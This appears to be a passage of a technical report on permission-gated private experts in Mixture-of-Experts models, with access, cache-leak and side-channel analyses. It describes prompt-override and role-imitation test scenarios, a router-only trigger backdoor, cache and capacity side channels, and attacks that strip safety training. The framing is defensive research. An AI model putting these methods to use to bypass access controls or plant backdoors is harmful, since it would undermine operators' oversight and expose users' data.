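Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM, adds a small, switchable module for each restricted subject next to the ordinary feed-forward block. During training, it sometimes turns on a random module for unrestricted text, so the model learns to handle such text with or without that module. The user's permissions, rather than a learned router, determine which modules run. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which allows 16 combinations.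 It performed about as well as five models trained separately on different selections of the data, using a fifth of the computation.

When only half the training text was labelled, the model without a subject's module predicted text on that subject as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. Filtering out the labelled text instead left performance at the 85% level, so GRAM removed more of the model's ability on the subject. The 60% partly reflects general language ability, which helps with any text. But GRAM doesn't provide non-interference, because the shared parameters learned from about half of the restricted batches. Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and don't know whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

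*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) never trains the shared parameters on private data. Each data owner freezes a copy of the same public model and trains one new expert, along with that expert's row of the router matrix, on their own data. The combined model contains all the experts, and their stacked rows form its router. An owner can withdraw by having their expert and its row removed. The combined model has eight experts per layer and selects four, so its layers work much like those of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

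The paper simulates seven data owners with different kinds of text, including news, code and mathematics. It reports an average improvement of 41% over the public model, but the scores in its main table rise from 42.4 to 52.4, which is 24%. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected other tasks.

FlexOlmo has an optional final step that tunes all the router's rows together on public text resembling the owners' data. If an owner later withdraws, the remaining rows still reflect that tuning, which would be a small breach of non-interference. Skipping the step lowers the average score only slightly, to 51.3.

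An owner might want to withdraw because the combined model can reproduce some of their documents. In another test, given the first 32 tokens of documents from the mathematics data, the public model reproduced 0.1% of the documents almost exactly, while the combined model reproduced 0.7%.

### Reading routes to flag unsafe requests

Routing can also help detect harmful requests, which is a different task from enforcing a permission. *RouteScan* (Lv, Xu et al., 2026) describes a detector for regulators who aren't allowed to read users' prompts or the model's answers. While the model processes a prompt, the detector counts the GPU threads each expert uses. This count closely tracks how many tokens the router sent to that expert. The detector then calculates each expert's share of the work in its layer and four summary numbers per layer, which gives 1,768 numbers for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It combines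 the most reliable of these in a simple statistical model.

The detector was tested on four models, using collections of harmful prompts it hadn't seen in training. Each harmful prompt was paired with a harmless one of similar wording. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, was between 0.919 and 0.999. With a fixed threshold, it classified 85% to 98% of prompts correctly.

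Unlike a mask, the detector can add up many weak signals, so it can work even if no expert specialises in harmful requests.

A detector also makes classification errors, which a correctly applied mask avoids because it doesn't classify requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and a detector correctly classifies 90% of harmful requests and 90% of harmless ones. It would flag about 101 of every 1,000 requests, and only about one of those would be harmful. Lv and colleagues deliberately made their harmless prompts similar to the harmful ones, so the false-alarm rate on everyday requests could be lower, but they didn't measure it. However, a mask can't detect harmful use by an authorised user, whereas a detector might.

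In RouteScan, the regulator reviews the data after the fact, so the detector doesn't block requests. An operator could use it to block them, but an attacker could then look for harmful prompts with ordinary-looking routes. Cloud and colleagues suggest monitoring a region that training has deliberately tied to a capability, since strong activity there would suggest that the model is using that capability.

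Routing data can also reveal information about users. Lv and colleagues tried to reconstruct synthetic medical prompts from the thread counts. They could partly predict whether a prompt concerned cancer, with an AUROC of about 0.73, but recovered no names, dates or other exact details. An operator who keeps routing records for audits therefore needs to protect them as user data.

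## Does masking private experts keep denied requests out?

Huang and Singh tested this by adding private experts to both example models. With masking, none of those experts ran for any request that the policy denied. The benefit to authorised users was less consistent, as the private experts improved results on some tests of tool use but not on another.

### A second pool of experts in the last two layers

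Huang and Singh started with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, instruction-tuned versions of the two models. They froze every existing parameter and added 16 private experts to each of the last two layers. These have the same dimensions as the existing experts, and a new router matrix with one row per private expert scores them.

In those two layers, a mask before top-k limits each request to one pool. Suppose again that Alice has permission and Bob doesn't. In the Qwen model, the router selects eight of the 16 private experts for each of Alice's tokens and eight of the 128 public ones for each of Bob's. In the other 46 layers, it selects from the same experts for both. If Bob's authorisation data is missing or malformed, the software treats that as a denial.

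In those two layers, Alice gets the private experts instead of the public ones, so the private experts have to do the ordinary work as well as their own.

The number of added parameters follows from the dimensions of the experts. Two layers with 16 experts each make 32 experts, and each expert has three matrices. For Qwen, the experts and their router rows come to

$$32 \times 3 \times 2{,}048 \times 768 + 2 \times 16 \times 2{,}048 = 150{,}994{,}944 + 65{,}536 = 151{,}060{,}480$$

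DeepSeek's experts are wider, so the total is larger:

$$32 \times 3 \times 2{,}048 \times 1{,}408 + 2 \times 16 \times 2{,}048 = 276{,}824{,}064 + 65{,}536 = 276{,}889{,}600$$

Both results match the trainable parameter counts that Huang and Singh report, so they trained only the added experts and their router rows. The additions amount to 0.5% of the Qwen model and 1.8% of the DeepSeek model.

Huang and Singh took their training data from ToolMind, a collection of tool-use examples. In tool use, a language model writes a structured request for other software to carry out, such as the name of a weather service and a city. They trained Qwen's private experts on 8,524 examples (16.1 million tokens) and DeepSeek's on 1,024 (1.6 million tokens), with the private pool always on. They repeated the Qwen training with three random seeds, and the final losses on held-out examples differed by less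 than 0.0002. They ran the main tests on only one of the three versions, so they didn't measure how much those test scores vary between training runs.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Huang and Singh make two claims about this design besides non-participation. Isolation of training means that training the private experts leaves every public parameter unchanged:

$$\theta_{\text{pub}}^{\text{after}} = \theta_{\text{pub}}^{\text{before}}$$

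Usefulness means that authorised requests get better results on some set of tasks D:

$$\Delta_D = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\bigl[S(x, \text{allow}) - S(x, \text{public})\bigr]$$

Here S is the score on task x, and "public" refers to the original model. The mask could work or fail regardless of whether the experts it is meant to protect are useful, so evidence for one claim provides little support for the others.

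Training leaves the public parameters unchanged because the optimiser, the code that updates parameters, never receives them. Their gradients don't have to be zero, and changing them might well have lowered the loss. To check that the public weights had stayed the same, Huang and Singh computed a fingerprint of them before and after training, a short code that would almost certainly change if any weight did. The fingerprints matched in all three Qwen runs and in the DeepSeek run. They also confirmed that each of the 32 private experts had received tokens and nonzero gradients, so none had gone untrained.

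### Testing access

The access tests on Qwen consisted of 64 scenarios, eight of each kind in the table. They included 152 policy events, or decisions about whether to allow a request, with 56 requests allowed and 96 denied. Huang and Singh give only these totals, but the scenario descriptions imply the following split, which adds up to them.

| Kind of scenario | What happens | Allowed | Denied |
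|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | The user tells the model to ignore the denial | 0 | 8 |
| Role imitation | The user's text claims a privileged role | 0 | 8 |
| Private names | The prompt mentions private experts or tools by name | 0 | 8 |
| Missing data | The authorisation field is absent | 0 | 8 |
| Malformed data | The field has the wrong name or type | 0 | 8 |
| Mixed batch | Eight requests alternate between allowed and denied | 32 | 32 |
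| Allow, deny, allow | One request runs three times as the policy changes | 16 | 8 |
| Cache isolation | A denied request tries to reuse an authorised cache, then runs without it | 8 | 16 |

No private expert ran for any of the 96 denied requests, and only private experts ran in the masked layers for the 56 allowed requests. The software rejected every attempt to reuse a cache across policies.

A correctly implemented mask keeps denied requests from using private experts, because it applies before top-k selection and no prompt can change it. In 24 of the denied requests, the user tried to gain access through the prompt, and only a serious programming error could have let any of them through. The mixed-batch and cache tests are more informative, because a program could easily shift the mask by one row or keep old data.

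The logic of the mask is stronger evidence than the tests, which check whether the code implements that logic correctly. If the 96 denials were a random sample of all possible requests, zero failures would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. A failure rate near 3% would be far too high for access control.

A log of selected experts could be wrong about what the GPU computed. Huang and Singh therefore put separate hooks on all 32 private experts, outside the logging code. The hooks counted 931 calls and 11,616 input rows, where a row is one token that one expert processes. The log had the same number of rows. Since a token uses eight experts in each of two layers, this corresponds to 726 tokens. When denied requests ran alone, the hooks recorded no calls. In mixed batches, the private experts run for the authorised rows, so one can't tell from the number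 of calls alone whether a denied row got through. Huang and Singh acknowledge that hooks don't prove what happens inside GPU kernels.

They also tested whether denial has lasting effects by running the benchmark prompts with access, then without it, then with access again. In both models, the final answers were identical to the first ones, so an operator can withdraw and restore access without changing the authorised model.

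### How much the private experts helped

Huang and Singh fixed the test questions, scoring rules and statistical tests before they saw any answers from the trained models. They used three sets of tool-use tasks for Qwen and one for DeepSeek. The fifth column of the table shows how many cases only the private version solved and how many only the public version solved.

| Model and test | Cases | Public | With private experts | Solved by only one version | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
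|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ToolMind | 100 | 56% | 61% | 5 to 0 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| Qwen, ToolFailBench | 75 | 50.7% | 72.0% | 16 to 0 | 0.000015 | 0.000031 |
| Qwen, CCTU | 160 | 15.0% | 14.4% | 3 to 4 | 0.77 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek, ToolMind | 100 | 9% | 36% | 27 to 0 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The p-values depend only on the cases where the two versions had different results. Qwen's ToolMind test had five such cases, and the private version did better in all of them. If both versions were equally likely to do better in each case, the chance of that would be (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or 0.031. This is the one-sided p-value, which counts only improvements. The two-sided p-value also includes the chance that the private version does worse in all five, which doubles it to 0.063, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

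Huang and Singh chose the one-sided test in advance, so they didn't pick it to get a better result. But five cases are weak evidence, and a single case in the other direction would have raised the one-sided p-value to 0.11. They also report a 95% interval of 1 to 10 points for the improvement, but warn against treating it as separate evidence because it comes from resampling the same 100 cases. None of those cases favoured the public model, so no resample can either. They had reduced the test from 160 cases to 100 to save GPU time, and estimated that it could reliably detect differences of about 18 points.

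The ToolFailBench result is much stronger. *ToolFailBench* (2026) classifies failures as skipping a necessary tool, ignoring its result, inventing a result or using a tool unnecessarily. The best of 19 models in the original benchmark got 86.33% right. Huang and Singh's main score covers 75 cases that require a tool. Both versions got 24 right out of another 25 cases that don't require one, so the private experts hadn't learned to call a tool every time.

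The benchmark's scoring rules may misjudge some answers, so Huang and Singh also had three language models grade them, without telling the models which version wrote each answer. The models marked 26 of the 75 cases right for the public version and 40 for the private version, a difference of 18.7 percentage points. Both scores are much lower than the 38 and 54 under the original rules, but the difference is close to the original 21.3 points, so it is more trustworthy than either score.

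CCTU tests tool use under complex constraints and uses software to check whether the model has met them. Huang and Singh set aside 160 of its problems until they had finalized everything else, then ran them once. The public version of the model solved 24 and the private version 23. The 95% interval for the difference (private minus public) runs from −3.75 to +2.5 percentage points, so the private experts probably didn't give even a modest improvement.

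They don't identify the reason. The private experts may have learned to write a single correct tool call but not to plan a series of them. The ToolMind test cases require one call and ToolFailBench is single-turn, while CCTU allows up to 20 rounds. But CCTU also differs in its constraints and difficulty, so this is only a guess.

DeepSeek improved the most, but it was tested only on material similar to the training examples. Learning to write valid output can't explain much of the gain, because five answers had malformed output without the private experts and four had it with them.

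All of these tests concern an improvement to a skill the public model already had. Qwen lists tool use as a strength of this version of its model, and the model still got more than half of the ToolMind cases right for a denied user. The experiment shows how to withhold such an improvement, but it didn't try to withhold secret facts or a capability the public model lacks.

### Which part of the design produced the gain

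Huang and Singh compared six versions of Qwen to separate the effects of the mask, the training and the prompt.

| Version | ToolMind | ToolFailBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| Original model with authorisation text in the prompt | 56.0% | 54.7% |
| Both pools available, no mask | 56.0% | 58.7% |
| Untrained private experts with the mask | 49.0% | 46.7% |
| Trained private experts with the mask | 61.0% | 72.0% |
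| LoRA | 55.0% | 70.7% |

Restricting the model to 16 untrained experts in the last two layers lowered the scores by 7 and 4 points, so the trained private experts had to make up for the loss of the public ones before they could improve on the original model. Training raised the scores by 12 and 25.3 points compared with the untrained experts.

Enabling both pools improved results less than enabling only the private one. Training always forced the private pool on, so its router rows never competed with the public ones, and the two sets of scores may not be comparable. The hard mask avoids this problem for authorised users and keeps other users out of the private pool.

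### Would an adapter work as well?

LoRA, the last version in the table, is a common way to fine-tune a model by training small additions to its weights. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, A and B. With the settings that Huang and Singh used, the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + 2BA$$

For a Qwen expert's matrix of 768 × 2,048 entries, B has 768 rows and 70 columns, and A has 70 rows and 2,048 columns. Together they have 197,120 parameters, about an eighth as many as the original matrix. Huang and Singh added such a pair to all three matrices of every public expert in the last two layers, 768 adapters in all. They made 116 of the adapters slightly smaller so that the total number of added parameters, 151,061,504, exceeded the number in the private experts by only 1,024.

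The two methods were about equally useful. The private experts did better by one case out of 75 on ToolFailBench and by six points on ToolMind, where they did better in seven of the eight cases on which the methods differed. The ToolMind difference was a secondary comparison, with a one-sided p-value of 0.035 (0.07 two-sided).

The training losses don't favour private experts either. Huang and Singh report that the loss fell by 41.7% for the private experts and 38.2% for LoRA, but the private experts started with a higher loss, 0.984 against 0.898, and finished with a higher one, 0.573 against 0.555. A new LoRA adapter normally leaves the model's output unchanged, so 0.898 is probably the original model's loss. Measured from there, the private experts reduced the loss by 36%.

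Huang and Singh added a switch that should have turned the adapters off for denied requests. They put hooks on all 1,536 thin matrices and ran the same 200 benchmark prompts with and without access. The hooks counted 2,887,794 calls with access and still counted 1,225, or 0.042% as many, when access was denied. Huang and Singh conclude that a software switch alone does not show that the parameters behind it went unused.

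That conclusion is right, but the stray calls look like a fault in this implementation rather than a property of adapters. LoRA doesn't require a program to compute BA for a denied request. If the program skips this step, the number of calls is zero by construction, as it is with the mask.

The count also suggests a fault. An expert has three adapters, each with two thin matrices, A and B, so running all of an expert's adapters should produce six calls. The count with access is exactly 6 × 481,299. But 1,225 is not a multiple of six, or even of two, although A and B work as a pair. So those calls can't have come only from experts running all their adapters. Huang and Singh don't trace the calls to a cause.

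The hook tests for the two designs also differed greatly in size. The hooks on private experts counted only 931 calls. A leak at the adapters' rate of 0.042% would add about 0.4 calls, so the test would probably have missed it. The expert log covers many more tokens and shows no violations, but it's part of the software under test.

Private experts have one practical advantage over adapters, which is that disabling them leaves fewer chances to make a mistake. The ordinary routing code already skips experts that a token didn't select, so one mask per layer is enough. The adapters are inside public experts that have to run for denied requests, so their switch has to work in 768 places, although a careful programmer could handle that.

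*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes AdapterSwap, a 2024 system that controls access by limiting which subject-specific adapters a request can use. Roland and colleagues trained an adapter for each of four restricted subjects on a model whose training data had excluded them. With one adapter on, the model performed about as well as one trained on the unrestricted data plus that subject. Performance generally fell when several adapters were on at once, so adapters may work better for requests with one permission than for requests with several.

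### Would two separate models be safer?

An operator could instead run two models, the original for most users and a further-trained copy for authorised ones. Huang and Singh didn't test this, and whether it is better depends on the operator's traffic.

Private experts need much less memory than a second copy of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen's 30.5 billion parameters take up 61 GB, while the private experts add 0.3 GB, about 1/200 as much. For DeepSeek, the figures are 31.4 GB and 0.55 GB. In the access tests on Qwen, peak memory was 61.4 GB, barely more than the original weights alone.

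This comparison overstates the cost of separate models for a large service, which has to run many copies anyway. Suppose an operator needs 20 copies of the model to handle its traffic, and a tenth of the requests are authorised. It can run the private version on two machines and the public version on the other 18, so the total is still 20. Separate models do add some cost, because authorised traffic that needs 1.2 machines will occupy two, and because splitting the traffic makes batches smaller.

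Separate models become impractical when users have many combinations of permissions. Ten independent permissions allow 1,024 combinations, and Roland and colleagues needed five times the parameters of a single model to cover only five combinations. In principle, a mask could handle many pools of private experts on one machine, although Huang and Singh tested only one permission.

Separate machines give stronger assurance, because a machine that has never loaded the private weights can't run them by mistake. The operator still has to trust the identity service and the software that sends each request to the right machine, and keep stored caches separate. Bob gets the original model in both designs, so using separate machines doesn't remove any of that model's existing abilities.

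Separate models seem the better choice when there is one valuable permission and enough authorised traffic to use a machine's full capacity. The mask makes more sense if authorised requests are rare or if there are many combinations of permissions to support.

### Why denied answers can differ from public ones

Qwen's answers to denied requests differed from the original model's in 15 of 100 cases on ToolMind and 99 of 100 on ToolFailBench, even though denied requests use only the original parameters. The weights' fingerprint was unchanged, and no private expert had run.

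The likely cause is rounding. Huang and Singh generated the two sets of answers in separate runs with different batches. As *LLM-42* (2026) explains, GPU programs choose the order of their additions partly by batch size, and the order affects the result when numbers are rounded. In bfloat16, for example, the numbers just above 256 are two apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two ones together first gives 258. GPUs usually add in a more precise format, so real errors are smaller, but they arise in the same way.

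These errors slightly change the score of each possible next token. Huang and Singh used greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest score, so most small changes make no difference. But if the top two tokens are nearly tied, a small change can reverse their order. The model then continues from different text, so the rest of the answer may differ too. Swapping experts at the selection boundary can make the differences larger.

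Other experiments show how common this is. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models on the same hardware in two 16-bit number formats, and between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs. Changing the format probably causes larger errors than changing the batch, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that a prompt can produce different text alone than it does in a batch, even under greedy decoding.

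ToolFailBench probably had more differing answers than ToolMind (99 versus 15) because its answers leave more room for different wording. A ToolMind answer is a tool call in a fixed format, whereas a ToolFailBench answer also has to use the tool's result. Longer answers also have more chances to differ. If each token had a 1% chance of changing, 18% of 20-token answers would differ somewhere, compared with 99% of 460-token answers.

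When Huang and Singh matched the conditions more closely, the differences disappeared. On CCTU, all the denied transcripts were identical to the public ones, and so were DeepSeek's answers on ToolMind. This supports the rounding explanation, although they didn't confirm it by varying only the batches.

The differences also affected the scores. On ToolFailBench, the denied version got 54.7% right and the original model 50.7%, a difference of three cases, even though both runs used the same parameters. Putting authorisation text in the prompt had raised the score by the same amount, so the apparent gain from the prompt may be noise. The denied version is also a fairer baseline for the private experts, because it ran in the same program as the authorised one. Against that baseline, the private experts improve the score by 17.3 points instead of 21.3, with 13 cases changing from wrong to right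 and none from right to wrong. The gain is still large, though Huang and Singh added this comparison after seeing the results.

An auditor comparing outputs would have raised a false alarm on 99 of 100 ToolFailBench cases. Comparing outputs can also miss a real violation. For example, if a private expert runs by mistake and lowers the probability of the leading token from 80% to 75%, greedy decoding still picks that token and the text stays the same.

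An operator could make the comparison more reliable by using more precise numbers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found almost no variation with 32-bit numbers. Storing Qwen's weights in 32 bits would double their memory to 122 GB. Du and Khan tried a method that needs fewer resources, recalculating only the final token scores in 32 bits when the leading tokens are close. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points, but it stopped helping at batch sizes of eight or more, and Huang and Singh used batches of eight.

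The first audit of DeepSeek ran into the same problem. It required identical scores for every token in the vocabulary across different batch sizes, and it failed. The failure stayed on record, and three requirements replaced the original one: the same experts for each row, identical scores at the same batch size, and the same next token in mixed batches. Batch size changes constantly in a busy service, so only the first of these checks would apply there directly.

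## What can a denied request still reach?

A denied request can use the whole original model. It may also pick up traces of what the private experts computed for someone else, because users share caches, hardware and text.

### The computation that everyone shares

A routing mask can withhold only the routed experts, so a denied request can still use the model's other active parameters. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, these make up 45% of the active parameters and are mostly attention and token embeddings. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share is about half, because two shared experts also run for every token.

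Huang and Singh's design shares even more of the model between Alice and Bob, because its mask applies in only two layers. The private experts that run for one of Alice's tokens have 2 × 8 × 4.72 million = 75.5 million parameters, or 2.3% of the active total. Bob can also use the other 97.7%.

An operator can therefore say that no private expert ran for Bob, but not that the model lacks the capability. Even leaving a subject out of training doesn't remove all ability in it. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in 48 categories. A model that never saw the category about deadlines predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through training, because the other stories taught it most of what it needed.

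Restricting only feed-forward computation may also miss part of a capability. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) rewrote the feed-forward matrices of Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model, so that software can switch off part of each one for a particular user. They then searched for settings that would make the model fail questions about hazardous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity without raising its perplexity on ordinary text by more than 10%.

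For cybersecurity, no setting stayed within that limit. The closest raised perplexity by 12% and didn't reduce accuracy on questions the search hadn't used. Vanagas and colleagues suggest that the ability may be spread over many parts of the model or depend on computation they didn't restrict, such as attention, but they haven't tested either explanation.

### How private computation gets into the KV cache

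Software numbers Qwen's 48 layers from 0 to 47, so the private experts are in layers 46 and 47. Let $x_{\ell,t}$ be the hidden state of token t when it enters layer ℓ. Attention computes a key and a value from it and stores both in the KV cache. Leaving out the adjustments for a token's position, these are

$$K_{\ell,t} = W^K_\ell\,\text{norm}(x_{\ell,t}), \qquad V_{\ell,t} = W^V_\ell\,\text{norm}(x_{\ell,t})$$

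The layer's experts run only after this step, and their output goes into the next layer's input:

$$x_{\ell+1,t} = u_{\ell,t} + \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(h_{\ell,t})$$

where $u_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state after attention and $h_{\ell,t}$ is its normalised copy. A private expert in layer 46 therefore changes $x_{47,t}$, from which layer 47 computes its keys and values. A private expert in layer 47 changes only the final hidden state, which the model uses to score the next token. No later layer stores keys or values computed from it.

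A private expert in layer ℓ can affect the stored keys and values of the 47 − ℓ layers after it. If Alice and Bob send the same prompt, their caches match in layers 0 to 46, apart from rounding, and differ in layer 47. The same reasoning applies to DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose private experts are in layers 25 and 26 of 27.

Suppose Bob reuses Alice's cache, and for simplicity treat the hidden state as a single number and ignore normalisation. After attention in layer 46, one of Alice's tokens has a hidden state of 1.0. The public experts would add 0.2, but the private ones add 0.6. If layer 47 doubles its input to compute the cached value, it stores 3.2 instead of 2.4. If one of Bob's tokens then gives this entry an attention weight of 0.5, its attention output changes by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The cached key also changes, which can alter the attention weight.

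No private expert runs during Bob's request, so the routing log and the hooks would both show a correct denial, even though private experts have influenced his answer. The request would also meet the formal definition of non-participation, which covers only the experts that run during a request.

Putting the private experts only in the last layer would keep their influence out of a prompt's cache, but they would still affect the text that the model writes. Suppose a private expert in layer 47 makes the model write "Tuesday" instead of "Friday" as a launch date. In the next step, "Tuesday" enters the model at layer 0 and affects the keys and values in every layer.

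If Alice loses her permission partway through a conversation, the software can clear the cache and reprocess the transcript with only public experts, but the transcript still contains the launch date. The operator has to decide separately whether denied requests may include text from authorised turns.

Alice can also send the answer to Bob, a case Huang and Singh exclude from their guarantee. Vanagas and colleagues treat users who share their outputs as one user with all of their permissions combined. If Alice may use a chemistry module and Carol a cybersecurity module, the operator should assume that together they can get answers from both.

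### Why caches need a policy tag

Serving programs often reuse cached keys and values between users. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the program divides a prompt into blocks and computes an identifier for each full block from its tokens and the previous block's identifier. If Alice and Bob start with the same long set of company instructions, the identifiers match and the second request reuses the first one's keys and values. If layer 46 has private experts, this reuse would cause the leak in the example.

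vLLM already handles a similar problem with LoRA adapters. The same text has different keys and values under different adapters, so the program includes the adapter's ID when it computes the block identifier. A routing policy changes the keys and values too, and needs the same treatment.

One way to add it is vLLM's "cache salt", an optional value in each request that goes into the first block's identifier. Each later identifier depends on the one before, so the salt changes all of them, and two requests can share a cache only if their salts match. The server would have to set the salt from the account's permissions and the model version, because if users could choose it, Bob could copy Alice's.

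By default, vLLM computes block identifiers with SHA-256, which makes it practically impossible for different blocks to get the same identifier. vLLM warns that its faster non-cryptographic options make such matches more likely, which could leak one customer's data to another.

Tagging caches by policy, as Huang and Singh do, limits how much a server can reuse. With a single permission, the server has to store a shared prompt at most twice, but with ten independent permissions it would have to process and store the prompt once for each combination in use, up to 1,024 times.

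### Identity, masks and tools

A mask enforces the access decision it receives, even if that decision is wrong. If Bob steals Alice's password, the identity service reports that Alice has logged in, the software opens the private pool, and the log shows an authorised request. The code that turns a policy into a mask can also be wrong. If an update renumbers the experts and this code still uses the old list, it will block the wrong ones. Even a correct mask has no effect if the GPU code never reads it, as with vLLM's fused kernels.

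Tools can bypass the policy even when the mask works correctly. Suppose the unreleased product plans that the private experts learned are also in a database the assistant can search. If the search tool uses the company's credentials instead of Bob's, the public model can look up the plans and quote them to him. Huang and Singh therefore require separate authorisation for tools, document retrieval and any actions the model takes.

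### Timing and limited expert capacity

A side channel reveals information through how a computation runs, such as its timing or memory use, rather than through its intended output. Prompt caching can create one because the server answers faster when it already has a prompt's keys and values. Bob could send a guess and learn from the delay whether someone else recently sent the same text. vLLM's salt prevents this between groups with different salts. Huang and Singh didn't analyse timing or memory side channels, or what the number of tokens sent to each expert might reveal.

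Users can also affect each other if experts have limited capacity. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), which describes an image model, sets a maximum number of tokens per expert for each batch. In this report's notation, for a batch of T tokens, it is

$$B = \text{round}\left(\frac{k\,T\,C}{N}\right)$$

where C is a factor that the developer chooses. With 1,024 tokens, 8 of 128 experts per token and C = 1, each expert processes at most 64 tokens. If Alice's tokens take all 64 places in a public expert, Bob's token has to do without that expert, and his output may change because of what Alice wrote. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) shows that an attacker can exploit this kind of interaction to learn about another user's text.

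Limited capacity would also let private experts affect Bob indirectly. They change the words in Alice's answer, and those words are then routed to public experts in the other 46 layers, where they may displace Bob's tokens. Separate caches wouldn't prevent this. A serving program can avoid it by running every expert that the router selects, as DeepSeek-V3 does, or by putting users with different permissions in separate batches.

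### Routing logs can reveal the text

A log kept to prove that denials worked can expose what users wrote. Lv and colleagues recovered no names or dates from each expert's total workload, but a list of the experts selected for each token contains far more information. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recorded these lists for 100 million tokens of web text in GPT-OSS-20B and trained a second model to reconstruct the text from the lists alone.

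Nuriyev and Kulp's method used the expert selections from all 24 layers to recover 91.2% of the tokens exactly in new 32-token passages. A simpler network that processed each token's experts separately recovered 63.1%. Nuriyev and Kulp haven't measured how well the method works with fewer layers or on much longer passages. They recommend protecting routing records as carefully as the text itself.

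An operator can audit private experts with a less detailed log that records, for each token, whether the public or the private pool ran in each of the two masked layers. This takes two bits per token and reveals almost nothing about the words.

Routing can also reveal what a model was trained on. In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three Mixture-of-Experts models and tried to identify the documents used for fine-tuning. For OLMoE and a set of scientific papers, an attack based on output probabilities identified 86.9% of the training documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Adding each expert's average routing score raised this to 95.3%. Across nine combinations of model and data, the increase ranged from 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points.

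Freezing the router during fine-tuning didn't help, because fine-tuning still changes the hidden states that the router takes as input, and its scores still carry the signal. In Huang and Singh's design, Bob's routing can't reveal the private training data in this way if his cache is clean. Alice's might, because the private router and experts were both trained on that data.

### Anyone who has the weights can remove the mask

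Someone who has all the weights and runs them on their own computer can delete the few lines of code that apply the mask. Vanagas and colleagues state the same limit for their method and assume that users can only send queries and read the answers. The guarantee therefore suits a hosted service, but even there it doesn't hold against an employee or intruder who can copy the private weights.

A developer could publish the original model and keep the private experts on its own servers. That protects those weights, but anyone with suitable data can train a replacement, such as LoRA adapters. In Huang and Singh's tests, LoRA adapters were about as useful as the private experts.

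### Changing only the router can change behaviour

*Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, presented at ICML 2026, tested whether someone could change a model's behaviour without changing its experts. The researchers fine-tuned only the router parameters of OLMoE-1B-7B on contaminated data. Afterwards, inputs containing a trigger produced the target behaviour about 99.8% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same.

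They then masked the expert that the trigger activated most in each layer. Across eight training runs, this reduced the rate of the target behaviour to about 23%. Masking comparable experts that weren't linked to the trigger had little effect. Most of the reduction came from masking one expert in layer 2.

That effect is much larger than most studies of existing experts have found, since models can often do without an expert or two. Here the fine-tuning had probably made the behaviour depend on a particular route. The trigger already favoured the same expert in models trained without the contaminated data, but in those models the route didn't control the output. An operator who looked only at which experts the trigger activated could therefore miss the change.

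*SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) cites several attacks on learned routers that weaken a model's safeguards by changing which experts run. An altered router can't get Bob past the mask, but it can change how the public model behaves for him.

Integrity checks therefore need to cover the router weights as well as the experts. They should also cover any selection biases and the configuration file, since both affect routing. These checks can only show whether the files have changed since the operator first recorded their fingerprints, so they would miss any earlier change to the router.

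### Making the shared computation safer

Integrity checks detect changes but don't make the public model any safer, so it still needs behavioural safeguards. *RASA* (2026) reports that ordinary safety training of a Mixture-of-Experts model can make the router favour experts that are already safe while leaving unsafe ones uncorrected. If routing later changes, the unsafe experts could run again, so RASA repairs them and retrains the router to use them consistently.

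Meng and colleagues avoid depending on the router by training only the shared experts, which run for every token. They add LoRA adapters to these experts and train the adapters on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The adapters have at most 0.25% as many parameters as the model.

In DeepSeekMoE-16B, SEAL reduced the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 61.3% to 8.5%. On prompts written to get around safety training, the share fell from 70.1% to 46.8%. Average scores on five general tests fell by no more than 1.4 points in any of the four models. But SEAL is weak protection against an attacker who has the model's weights. Fine-tuning the protected DeepSeek model on 300 harmful examples raised the share to 86.5%, compared with 94.1% for the unprotected model.

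SEAL can also make a model with small shared experts more vulnerable to attack. When the attacker disabled safety-related neurons in the routed experts of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model answered 13.2% of harmful requests with SEAL and 5.9% without it. Meng and colleagues suggest that most of this model's safety training is in its routed experts, and that changing the shared experts may have disturbed that training.

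In a test on Qwen1.5-MoE, the attacker disabled neurons in both routed and shared experts, and training both kinds worked best. The model answered 26.3% of harmful requests with no extra training, 25.9% after three routed experts were trained, 16.6% after the shared expert was trained, and 4.8% after all four were trained. Meng and colleagues describe this as combining SEAL with a router-level defence, but they trained routed experts and leave combinations with actual router defences to future work. SEAL can't be used on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has no shared experts.

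### The mask can't judge the decision

*No More, No Less* (2026) divides access control inside a language model into three parts: signals about the request, a rule that decides what the request may use, and a mechanism that applies the decision. A routing mask is only the mechanism. If the rule allows Alice to use a chemistry expert, the mask lets her use it for harmful as well as legitimate purposes, and if the rule wrongly excludes Bob, the mask still blocks his access on every token.

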